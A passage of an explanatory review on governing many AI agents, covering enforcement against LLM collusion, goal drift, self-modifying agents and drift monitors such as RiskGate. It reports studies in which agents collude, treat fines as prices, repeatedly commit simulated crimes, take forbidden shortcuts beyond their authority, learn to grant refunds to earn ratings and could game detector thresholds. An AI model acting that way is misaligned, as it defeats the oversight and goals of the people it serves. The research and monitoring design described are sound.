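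The first penalty was a warning, which cost nothing. Fines came next, at 35% of a round's profit, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of $200. The last penalty was suspension, which stopped a firm's production for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Warnings and suspensions expired. A fined firm could return to good standing through clean behaviour, or earn a credit with two rounds of recovery and use it to lower its fine by one level. It got no such relief while concentration stayed above 0.65.

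The deterrence condition shows why the fines rise. Suppose collusion raises a firm's profit in a round from 1,000 to 1,200. A fine of 35% of the 1,200 is 420, so the expected fine outweighs the gain of 200 only if the chance of being fined is at least 48%. A fine of 100% is 1,200, so a 17% chance is enough.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
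| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean tier, two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Mean tier, two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Mean tier, two Gemini 2.5 Flash firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

Enforcement lowered the mean collusion tier in all six configurations. The written prohibition improved Grok-4 Fast's score but worsened GPT-5 Mini's. Even with enforcement, about a quarter of the runs ended in strong or severe collusion.

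### Was it the fines or the notices?

The firms under enforcement also received a notice in their prompts every round. It described the possible penalties, gave both firms' current status and advised firms with a warning or a fine to "diversify across commodities". A model could follow this advice regardless of the money at stake.

The written prohibition also banned specialisation, so a plain instruction can't explain the whole improvement. But its text never changed and mentioned only that someone might monitor the firms, while the enforcement notices contained specific threats and new feedback. None of the three reported conditions used notices without fines or fines without notices, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

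The threat of penalties alone seems not to have been enough. According to the enforcement log, the controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, and it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines in total. A fully effective deterrent would rarely need to be used. The log contains little evidence about suspension because the controller suspended firms only 12 times. It rejected 244 other requests because the firms had not coordinated for long enough.

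The results may also overstate the benefit to customers. The detector penalised concentration and specialisation, which the collusion tier also measured. Firms could therefore improve their score by making some of each product while still keeping total output low and prices high. Total profits did fall by 16% compared with no governance, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the fines.

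Firms can game fixed thresholds in this way. If one firm has 77% of a market and the other 23%, concentration is 0.646, just low enough to qualify for relief from a fine. The specialisation test might still catch them, but a firm that learned both thresholds could stay just inside them. The experiment also had only two firms, which could not sign contracts, leave the market or face new competitors. Coordination is easier to detect there than in a market with many firms, where a detector would also have to identify which firms were coordinating.

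### When a fine becomes a price

Announcing a penalty can reduce compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models to recommend a printer toner supplier. A regulation required companies to use certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

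Some prompts mentioned no fine. Others described a $2,400 fine with an "unlikely" audit, a $4,800 fine with a "possible" audit or a $7,200 fine with a "likely" one. If these words mean chances of 20%, 50% and 80%, the expected fines are $480, $2,400 and $5,760. Only $480 is clearly less than the saving.

When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. Its compliance fell to 34% with the small fine and returned to 100% with the large one. Gemma 4's compliance fell from 100% to 48% with the small fine. Five of the twelve models stayed at 100%. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little, but the drops for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 are too large to be noise.

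Okamoto and colleagues compare the effect to Gneezy and Rustichini's study of day-care centres, where fining parents for late collection led more of them to come late. The parents apparently treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. A head office with such a model should either set the expected penalty above the gain or leave the figures out of the prompt.

News of actual enforcement raised compliance in some models. With softer wording of the rule and the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied in only 8% of trials, but in 92% when the prompt mentioned that another company had been fined. But under the same wording and fine, a pressing deadline reduced compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models.

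Nobody in this experiment paid a fine, so it tests only the threat of one. The company, not its purchasing agent, would have paid, so it would have had to rely on the agent to take that loss into account.

### When agents must pay to punish

In the Cournot experiment, a program imposed the fines, and the firms paid nothing for enforcement. If agents have to punish each other at their own expense, each has a reason to leave it to the others.

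Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied this problem with sets of seven agents over 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could put some into its group's pot. The pot grew by 60%, and the group's members shared it equally. If all seven agents were in one group, each token an agent contributed returned 0.23 tokens to that agent, so keeping all 20 tokens left it about 15.4 tokens better off than contributing them.

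Each round, the agents also chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions received extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on punishing or rewarding each other. Each token spent took three tokens from another member as a punishment or gave it one as a reward. If the other six members each spent one token to punish a free-rider, it would lose 18 tokens, more than it had gained. Each member therefore had to spend only a little to make free-riding unprofitable, provided enough of them were willing to punish.

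Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 in a comparable human experiment, and almost always joined the group with sanctions. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, contributed 5.4 and joined that group only 28% of the time. Other reasoning models fell between these two.

The successful groups hardly used punishment. Llama punished about once for every 17 rewards, while people in the human experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. The Llama groups may have cooperated because the model tends to cooperate anyway, not because of the threat of punishment.

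*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tests this more directly by running a similar game with and without punishment. It used six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, in groups of four. In human experiments, the option to punish raises final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. Among these agents, it lowered them at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Three of the six sizes tended to punish the agents that had contributed more. The largest model aimed its punishments at low contributors, but contributions still fell. These models are small by current standards, and those in *Corrupted by Reasoning* date from early 2025 or before, so newer agents may behave differently.

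*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites two results that favour punishment. In *Law in Silico* (2025), harsher perceived punishments lowered simulated crime in single decisions. In a donation game, costly punishment helped one model's population to keep cooperating.

Preventing cheating may still work better than punishing it. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 agents barter three goods, and an agent could cheat by accepting another's goods and delivering nothing. They compared eight arrangements, including sanctions that also reduced the punisher's own gains and a version of the Cournot experiment's escalating penalties. The best was a neutral mediator that could carry out both sides of a trade, which removes the chance to cheat. The most effective attack they found reduced honest agents'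 gains by 13.3%, but the market never collapsed.

Agents can also write the rules themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a simulated fishery and voted on rules that software carried out. Self-government raised the survival rate of the whole group by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when there were too few fish to support all five agents.

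### An agent that offends again at once

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared prevention and sanctions in the same simulated town. Ten agents, all running one Grok model, could work, talk and vote. They could also commit crimes by issuing commands to punch or intimidate another agent, steal from it or set fire to a building. In one study, agents committed 191 crimes over five runs without enforcement. When software blocked these commands, they committed none. When sanctions instead followed a proven report, they committed 267 crimes under one standard of proof and 260 under another, but few victims walked to the police station to report anything.

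The next study let agents report crimes from anywhere. When proof depended on witnesses, with odds based on Australian crime statistics, 42% of reports led to a sanction. When the town could check a signed record of every action, 92% of reports did. Agents committed 154 crimes in total under the witness system and 118 with the signed record.

A single agent, Anchor, committed 86% of these crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time, or one turn.

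The deterrence condition explains part of this. An offender gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven, so the penalty could deter only if at least 38% of such acts led to a sanction. Agents reported only about 33% of crimes. Even if every report had been proven, the expected loss would have been about 69 points, less than the 80 gained. At that reporting rate, a penalty of 243 points would have made the expected loss exceed the gain.

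It might not have stopped Anchor, whose profile called for "productive conflict" and physical confrontation. In its stated reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. The other nine agents did commit fewer crimes with the signed record, 11 compared with 28. But they were also told in their prompts that proof was certain, so the study, like the Cournot experiment, can't separate the effect of enforcement from the effect of announcing it.

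Sanctions also put the agents that reported crimes at risk. In the same study, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Prevention has a different weakness because it covers only the actions on its list. In an earlier run, the software limited the number of intimidations, and once the agents reached the limit, they turned to punching.

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin tested a record system they had designed themselves, but they registered their plans in advance and published every run. The study used only one model and had one dominant offender, so it gives strong evidence that sanctions can fail but little evidence about how often they do.

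### Agents with nothing to lose

A fine can change a language model's behaviour if the fine appears in the model's prompt and hurts a goal the model is pursuing. The Cournot firms had instructions to maximise profit, and their notices listed the fines. If head office scores a purchasing agent only on full shelves, the agent has no such reason to avoid a fine. Head office could give it one by deducting the fine from the region's allowance for the following week, but the region's customers would then find emptier shelves.

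Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also suggest using records of warnings, fines and recoveries to train models to stay within the rules, but they leave this to future work.

An agent also can't lose more than it has. If it controls 500 and can gain 1,000 from a violation, no fine will deter it, even if head office catches every offence. A deposit paid in advance solves this problem, but deposits of 4,000 from each of 20 purchasing agents would tie up 80,000, most of the chain's weekly budget.

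Penalties are weakened in the same way when agents can switch to new identities. If an agent faces a fine of 4,000 but can abandon its account and register a new one for 50, its real penalty is only 50. At a 25% chance of detection, the expected cost of a violation is 12.50.

Reputation has the same weakness. In one arrangement that Ng and Shen tested, every agent started with a score of 1. After each trade, the new score was 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the agent had delivered. An agent that cheated ten times in a row would fall to about 0.35. If it could return under a new name, it would be back at 1, although its empty trading history might make others cautious. The agents in that market could not change names, and the Cournot firms could not leave and return, so neither experiment shows how well its penalties would work if agents could easily take new identities.

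One remedy is to give each agent an identity it cannot discard, such as a cryptographic key tied to a verified owner. Another is to limit what newcomers can do. If a new agent can gain at most 10 from a violation, even the expected loss of 12.50 is enough to deter it. But honest newcomers must work under the same limits until they build up a record.

The retail chain owns all its purchasing agents, so a fine only moves money between its own accounts. Head office would do better to treat repeated violations as a sign that it should reduce an agent's permissions, rewrite its instructions or change the model. Replacing the agent with a fresh copy of the same model and prompt would change little. In the simulated town, Anchor's profile called for conflict and stayed the same through all 54 sanctions, and editing it might have done more than any of them.

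If another company owns the agent, the penalty can fall on that company, which has money and a legal identity that outlasts any one agent. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that contracts, courts and regulators can still hold owners to account, but only with evidence of what the agents did.

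## How does local adaptation drift from central goals?

An agent can move away from head office's goals without breaking a rule, which leaves nothing to penalise. Suppose complaints about late deliveries lead the northern purchasing agent to favour whichever supplier delivers fastest. Six months later it pays 15% more per crate than agents in other regions, although every order has gone to an approved supplier and stayed within the weekly limit. Head office gave the agents freedom to respond to local conditions, so it can't simply forbid such changes and has to work out which ones it wants.

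### Telling adaptation from drift

A useful test is whether the centre would endorse a local change if it knew the local facts. If a closed road cuts off the north's cheapest supplier and the agent pays more for another one, it has adapted, because head office would do the same. If the road reopens in March and the agent still pays the higher price in September, this is goal drift, a growing gap between what an agent or region pursues and what the centre intended. The orders look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing whether the road is open.

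Under this test, an agent has not necessarily drifted if it abandons its original plan or breaks a rule that head office would have waived. An agent can also break a rule without changing its aims, as in constraint drift.

The test is hard to apply because head office often learns the local facts from the agent it is checking. Head office may also not have decided what it wants, since "keep customers happy at a reasonable price" doesn't settle whether faster delivery is worth 15%. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls it an open challenge to distinguish an agent that changes its priorities after new intelligence from one that acts on a wrong reading of its orders.

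### Two regions that train one model

Drift can arise even when every region follows its instructions exactly. Federated learning is a case simple enough to solve mathematically. Each region trains a copy of a shared model on its own data, and a centre averages the copies, so the regions don't have to share that data.

Suppose the north and south share a forecasting model with a single adjustable number, w. Their losses, which measure how badly the model serves them, are

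north: ½w²  south: (9/2)(w − 10)².

The north's loss is lowest at w = 0 and the south's at w = 10. The curvatures of the two losses are 1 and 9, so an error of a given size adds nine times as much to the south's loss as to the north's. The combined loss is lowest where its slope, w + 9(w − 10), is zero, which is at w = 9.

In each round, both regions start from the shared w, take K steps down their own slopes with a step size of 0.1, and send back the result. One step in the north changes w to w − 0.1w, or 0.9w. One step in the south leaves a tenth of the distance to 10. After K steps, the north has 0.9ᴷw and the south has 10 + 0.1ᴷ(w − 10). The process settles where the average of these two equals the w that they started from:

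w = 10(1 − 0.1ᴷ) / [(1 − 0.9ᴷ) + (1 − 0.1ᴷ)].

| Local steps per round | Shared number settles at | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 45 |
| 2 | 8.39 | 47 |
| 5 | 7.09 | 63 |
| 10 | 6.06 | 88 |
| Very many | 5.00 | 125 |

With one step per round, the size of each region's step reflects how much it has at stake. At w = 9, the north's step lowers w by 0.9 and the south's raises it by 0.9, so the average stays at 9. With very many steps, each region reaches its own favourite number, and the average of 0 and 10 is 5, which no longer reflects that the south has more to lose.

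Averaging after every step would avoid the problem but would require ten times as many messages as averaging after every ten steps. The problem arises only because the regions must share one number. If the north could use 0 and the south 10, neither would lose anything, and head office should approve the difference.

### FedProx and SCAFFOLD

FedProx limits this drift by penalising distance. It adds (μ/2)(w − shared w)² to each region's loss, so a region moves far from the shared number only if it gains a lot by doing so. If each region fully solves its penalised problem, the process settles at

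w = 45(1 + μ) / (9 + 5μ).

With no penalty, the result is 5. With a penalty of μ = 9 it is 8.33, and with μ = 99 it is 8.93. A larger penalty brings the result closer to 9 but slows learning. Each round closes 30% of the remaining gap when μ is 9, and less than 5% when μ is 99.

SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each step instead. Each region records the slope of its own loss at the shared number, and the centre sends every region the average of these slopes. At every local step, a region subtracts its own recorded slope and adds the average. At w = 9 the slopes are 9 and −9, which average to zero, so the corrected slope is zero in both regions. Neither region moves, however many local steps they take.

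This removes the bias, but the messages are about twice as long, and each region must keep its record between rounds, which is awkward if regions take part only occasionally. The corrections can also overshoot. In a simplified version where both regions refresh their records at the start of each round, ten local steps turn an error of 1 into −0.91, and with twelve steps the error grows each round. The centre can prevent this by moving only halfway to the average. With ten local steps, each round then removes about 95% of the error.

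This applies literally only to agents whose parameters a centre averages, and most agents built on language models don't learn this way. The 20 purchasing agents might all run the same fixed model and adapt through their notes, prompts and tools, and a centre can't average notes as it does parameters. *Agent Drift* (2026) points out that such agents drift even though their parameters never change, because their earlier outputs return to them through shared memory. For these agents the federated example is only an analogy. It suggests that a region left to adapt alone for longer may move further from a good compromise, but it gives no estimate of how far.

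### Agents under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. They told an agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then gave it news stories and emails with arguments for the opposite goal, but no order to switch. The drift score is how far the share of the budget that goes to suitable stocks falls below its level in a run without this pressure. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

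All four models drifted when the prompt merely stated the goal. Scores averaged over 20 runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents meant to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those meant to cut emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt called the goal the agent's "one and only goal".

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily as a means to later emission cuts, notice when it had made enough, and then switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments). The models were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at choosing new ones.

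To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced only the agent's own replies with meaningless text, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that drift depends more on agents copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour than on the distance back to the original instruction, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

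Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model they tested except GPT-4o mini. They then asked the newer models to continue from a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. In another test, several models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to sort a queue of patients, most models recovered well.

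Head office may not get rid of the drift by replacing the northern agent with a better model, because the new agent will read the old one's notes and emails, which contain six months of examples of paying more for speed.

Pressure can also work through values a model learned in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout, and placed arguments against the rule in code comments. One rule favoured speed and barred the agent from rechecking users' login tokens. When the comments contained security arguments, GPT-5 mini broke this rule in all ten runs by the ninth task. GPT-5 mini drifted little when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Another model, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from a rule that protected privacy.

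In a related test, some comments warned that auditors had objected to the practice the rule required. Head office might well endorse breaking the rule if such a warning were true, but not if an attacker had planted it. Saebo and colleagues counted every departure from the rule as a violation, which makes sense in an experiment, but a real agent often can't tell whether a warning is true or planted.

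### Long runs without pressure

Run length alone seems to cause little drift in the newest coding agents. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built 3D browser games from written specifications. A build took hours and around a thousand model calls, and software compressed the agent's history several times. A reviewing model sampled the agents' operations and judged whether each one still served the task. For the three systems with reported figures, 96% to 100% of the sampled operations did.

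The same reviewer checked whether agents kept to their initial plans. On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its plan in every sampled operation at the start, but in 91.4% during the last quarter of the run. All of its sampled work on those games still served the goal. Most of the unplanned work came from features approved after the agent had written the plan, so Bai and colleagues classify it as adaptation.

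Nobody was trying to divert these agents, and each had a single detailed specification. Averages can also hide rare failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes an earlier test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model got stuck in a loop in some runs and rarely recovered.

An agent can also keep to its goal but exceed its authority. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, wrote 648 tasks that each had a permitted route and a tempting forbidden shortcut. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email could find everything it needed in one contact record but could also search a manager's mailbox. The most capable of the 13 models took a forbidden step in 43% to 61% of runs, with no attacker involved. Most often they collected too much data early on, which means long exposure was not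 the main cause.

For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without a forbidden step, so the shortcuts were usually unnecessary. But when people checked a sample of 20 tasks, they found a workable permitted route in only 70%. Cao and colleagues also designed the tasks to tempt agents, so the figures don't measure how often agents take forbidden shortcuts in ordinary work.

### Agents that change themselves

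Agents that learn from their own records can drift suddenly. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer service agent that stored its past cases. Its behaviour stayed stable for more than 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. By round 60, its performance on safety tests had collapsed. A purchasing agent could similarly learn to claim emergencies after one false claim filled the shelves.

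Even harmless records can make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. In another test, a coding agent summarised useful strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work. It had refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but refused only 54.4% with the summaries in its context. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, the refusal rate rose only to 66.9%.

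Restoring an agent's original instructions may not restore its behaviour. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's description of itself from careful to decisive and let it store memories of users who wanted quick, confident answers. The agent's decisiveness, as scored by another model, rose from 2.0 to 7.0. When Tallam restored the original description, the score fell only to 5.4, so 68% of the increase remained.

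This was a small test with one model and five tasks. The score also rewarded brevity, so it may partly reflect a change of style. And because the memories recorded what users had asked for, head office might approve of some of what remained. Even so, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the same difficulty more generally, saying that controls that stop an action usually don't repair the memory or workflow that led to it. Head office would have to restore the northern agent's notes as well as its prompt, and would then lose whatever the agent had correctly learned since the last backup, such as which roads flood.

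Agents that revise themselves can also lose differences that the centre wants. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents short statements of values and let them improve their own programs over 15 sessions. Across six tasks, agents whose values favoured bold changes did better than agents with no stated values, and agents with cautious values did worse. When the agents could rewrite their values, the gap narrowed because the bold agents did less well and the cautious agents did better. If head office wants a cautious agent for payments and a bold one for finding suppliers, it should prevent the agents from changing those instructions. In their main experiments, Liang and colleagues did this by restoring the original text before every session.

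### Limits on how far a region may depart

The simplest remedy is to limit local departures. Head office could let a region pay up to 5% more than a central reference price and require an explanation for anything higher. The northern agent would then have had to report the closed road, or report that it had no such reason, long before the difference reached 15%.

A hard limit can also block a useful correction. In the federated example, suppose the shared number starts at 5 and neither region may move more than 1 from it in a round. Without the limit, the north would send back 1.7 after ten steps and the south would send back 10. With the limit, they send back 4 and 6. The average is still 5, so the shared number never changes, although the best value is 9. The FedProx penalty avoids this because it lets the south, which has more at stake, move further than the north.

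Local changes can also be set to expire. If permission to use the more expensive supplier lapses after four weeks unless head office renews it, someone has to check whether the road is still closed. Very short periods would bring back the many requests that local control was meant to prevent, so the period should depend on how quickly local facts change and how much harm an outdated exception could do.

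Another option is to catch drift while an agent is working. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a separate steering agent trained to detect and correct it. Drift is hard to catch this way because it develops from steps that each look reasonable.

### Rules about regional rules

If regions write their own rules, head office can govern those rules without reviewing every order. King (2016) developed a formal method for this in *Governing Governance*, using institutions at several levels. For example, national laws must respect European directives, which must respect a charter of rights.

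The method relies on rules of the form "A counts as B in context C". A piece of paper with certain symbols counts as money in the European Union, for instance. Such rules connect specific regional rules to abstract central ones. Suppose head office says that no region may shut out new suppliers, and the north decides to buy only from firms that have delivered to the chain for two years. The northern rule doesn't mention new suppliers, but if requiring a two-year record counts as shutting them out, a program can detect the conflict before the agent rejects a supplier.

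King also shows how to find the smallest additions, deletions or changes that would make a set of rules comply while staying close to what its designers intended. For example, the north might keep its rule but exempt small trial orders.

Other rules determine when a rule change is valid. Head office could require a region to publish a rule for seven days before it takes effect. A private note in an agent's memory would then have no authority, however often the agent acted on it. These procedures are hard to check because one change can alter the conditions for the next. If the north first redefines "published" to include its own notes, it can adopt its next rule without telling anyone. King's framework includes formal reasoning for deciding which changes are valid in such cases.

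This approach works on written rules, but the northern agent kept choosing fast suppliers without ever adopting a rule in their favour. Head office could require agents to record any lasting change as a proposed rule, although an agent that has drifted may not detect that it has changed.

### When the central rule is wrong

Sometimes a region departs from a rule because the rule is bad. Dell'Anna and colleagues propose a supervisor that revises rules while the system runs. It records whether agents obey each rule, under what conditions, and whether the system meets its objective. If the system fails when agents obey a rule, the supervisor might relax it. If the system fails when agents disobey, the supervisor might tighten the rule or raise the fine for breaking it.

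A rule may also suit only some conditions. In one example, cars at one end of a narrow road must wait for cars from the other end. This works in light traffic, but when many cars come from the end with priority, the queue at the other end grows too long. Making the rule stricter or looser would not help much, so the supervisor replaces it.

Suppose head office allows orders only on Mondays, to earn a bulk discount. Shelves were empty in 8 of the 20 recorded weeks when regional agents obeyed, and in 2 of the 20 when they disobeyed. The rule may be too strict, or the agents may have disobeyed mainly in weeks when suppliers had plenty of stock. To find out, head office could let five randomly chosen regions order on any day for a month and compare their shortages with those in the other regions.

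Head office should judge the rule by whether the shelves stay stocked and at what cost, not by how many agents break it. If it relaxed a rule whenever violations became common, it would be adjusting the rule to match the agents' drift. Dell'Anna and colleagues assume perfect monitoring and report no experiments, so their proposal doesn't show how well a supervisor would avoid such mistakes with real data.

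### Detecting drift from behaviour

Head office can't investigate every change, so it might use statistics to decide where to look. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares recent behaviour with a reference period:

D = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is the recent share of each kind of action and q is its share in the reference period. The result is zero if nothing has changed. If emergency orders rise from 5% of the northern agent's orders to 20%, D is 0.2 ln(0.20/0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.80/0.95), or about 0.14.

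Whether this is more than chance depends on the number of orders. If the true rate is still 5%, the probability of two or more emergencies in ten orders is about 9%, and the probability of 20 or more in 100 orders is less than one in a million.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) builds this measure into a system called RiskGate. To estimate the risk that no single action reveals, RiskGate adds up drift in behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups, and suspicious sequences of actions. It allows an action only if the evidence that the agent will act correctly exceeds this estimate by a safety margin. Marín and Chaudhary describe this as a design principle, not a theorem.

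RiskGate has two proven properties. First, each stage can only tighten earlier decisions, so if one stage blocks an order, no later stage can approve it. The proof assumes that the stages run one after another and doesn't cover stages that run at the same time or partly fail. Second, the system's automatic controller always has a permitted move, because it may always stop the agent. This is reassuring for safety, but it doesn't guarantee that agents can keep working, since a system that stopped every agent on the first day would also satisfy it.

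The rest is untested. Marín and Chaudhary conjecture that the three parts cover the failures documented so far, but they leave quantitative testing to later work, so there are no figures for how much real drift RiskGate would miss or how many false alarms it would raise. They argue that agents can go wrong within hundreds of operations, based partly on a simulation in which drift typically began after 73 interactions. The game-building agents made around a thousand calls and kept to their goals, so the timescale must depend heavily on the model and the task.

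### How detection can punish legitimate differences

The divergence would be 0.14 whether the northern agent invented its emergencies or a snowstorm caused them. The measure shows that behaviour has changed, but not whether head office would approve of the change if it knew about the snow.

Some regions also differ permanently. Suppose 15% of orders from an island with an unreliable ferry are genuine emergencies, compared with 5% elsewhere. If the detector uses the whole chain as its reference, it will keep flagging the island even though nothing there has changed. If it uses the island's own history, these alarms stop, but the detector will miss any bad practices that were there from the start. If the reference period also moves forward every month, the detector will miss drift that is slow enough.

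Small regions face a further problem, which Marín and Chaudhary call bias accumulation. A region with little data gets stricter thresholds. These block more of its actions, the system records the blocks as anomalies, and the anomalies seem to justify the strict thresholds. RiskGate's automatic controller is only allowed to tighten limits or stop the agent, so someone outside the loop has to relax the thresholds.

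RiskGate also tests for unequal treatment by comparing one group with all the others. Suppose the system blocks 12 of the island's 100 orders (12%) and 38 of the other regions' 1,900 (2%). The difference is about six standard errors, too large to be chance. But the test can't distinguish between the system treating the island unfairly and the island's agent placing bad orders more often.

More frequent checks bring more false alarms. If head office tests 20 regions every week and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, it can expect one false alarm a week even if no region changes. Cutting each test's rate to 0.25% keeps the weekly chance of any false alarm below 5%, but head office will then take longer to notice small real changes.

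Head office should therefore usually investigate an alarm before imposing a block. For the island, it could check the ferry company's records, which the agent doesn't control. If they confirm the cancellations, it can approve a separate reference rate of 15% and review it when the ferry timetable changes. During the investigation, it might hold back only unusually large orders, since blocking all emergency orders would leave the island's shelves empty.

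## What changes as the number of agents grows?

Some problems grow in proportion to the fleet. A head office that tests 200 regions for drift instead of 20 can expect ten times as many false alarms, but more staff could handle them. A harder problem is that agents may behave differently in a large fleet. In the stock model, an ordering rule that is safe for ten agents makes fourteen unstable. Experiments with language models have found several other effects of size, but nearly all used games or benchmarks. Evidence from large teams doing real work comes almost entirely from software projects.

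### Groups of 4 and groups of 64

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. A model described each strategy in words and then translated it into a short program that played the game, so the model didn't have to be queried for every move. Half the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, using words such as "altruistic", and half for one that served the player, using words such as "selfish". Three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) wrote 9,216 strategies in total.

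The programs played three games of 20 rounds each. Each player chose whether to cooperate and saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round. In the first game, players could pay into a pot, which doubled and went back to everyone in equal shares. In the second, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the third, players harvested a stock that regrew, but if everyone harvested heavily while it was full, they destroyed it for good. A score of 0% meant the worst possible total for the group and 100% the best.

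Willis and colleagues then had the strategies compete in a simulated population of 512 users. Each user chose a model and one of the two kinds of instruction, and their agents played in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared earnings with another user and was more likely to copy the other user's choices if that user had earned more. The table shows the population after 2,000 generations.

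| Game | Score, groups of 4 | Score, groups of 64 | Users serving the group, groups of 4 | Users serving the group, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pot | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared stock | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In small groups, cooperators sometimes meet only other cooperators, and they then do so well that other users copy them. If half the users favour cooperation, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of containing only cooperators. For a group of 64, the chance is less than 1 in 10¹⁹.

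The shared pot also rewards cooperation less as the group grows. A player who puts in 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Some of the collapse therefore comes from the rules of the game and would affect any self-interested player. Many real resources work the same way. For example, a purchasing agent that leaves a crate for others gets little of the benefit when 199 other agents share the warehouse.

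The models also differed in ways that a test with few agents would miss. In the shared-stock game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mix of instructions. In groups of 64, they scored only about 50% even when every strategy was meant to serve the group. The group-serving strategies from Claude and GPT did well at every size.

These programs couldn't communicate, recognise each other or revise their strategies, so Willis and colleagues treat the results as signs of risk, not forecasts. Head office could still create the same kind of selection by accident. If it copied the prompt from the region with the best figures each month, it would favour agents that took more than their share of the warehouse. It could avoid this by judging a prompt on the whole chain's results when many regions use it.

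### Does a team need a leader?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of organising a team of agents on practical tasks, testing 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. Agents in an independent team work separately, and a final step joins their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, a lead agent hands out the work and checks the results. Agents in a decentralised team debate with each other. A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets workers exchange messages. Each team had the same total token budget as a single agent, about 4,800 tokens per trial.

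| Structure | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how often teams failed. Independent teams failed at 63% of tasks and single agents at 53%, which is about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. A lead agent's checks caught some mistakes. For example, agents overlooked facts established earlier at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones.

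Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a centralised team 63.1%. One worker could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. The lead agent then combined their findings.

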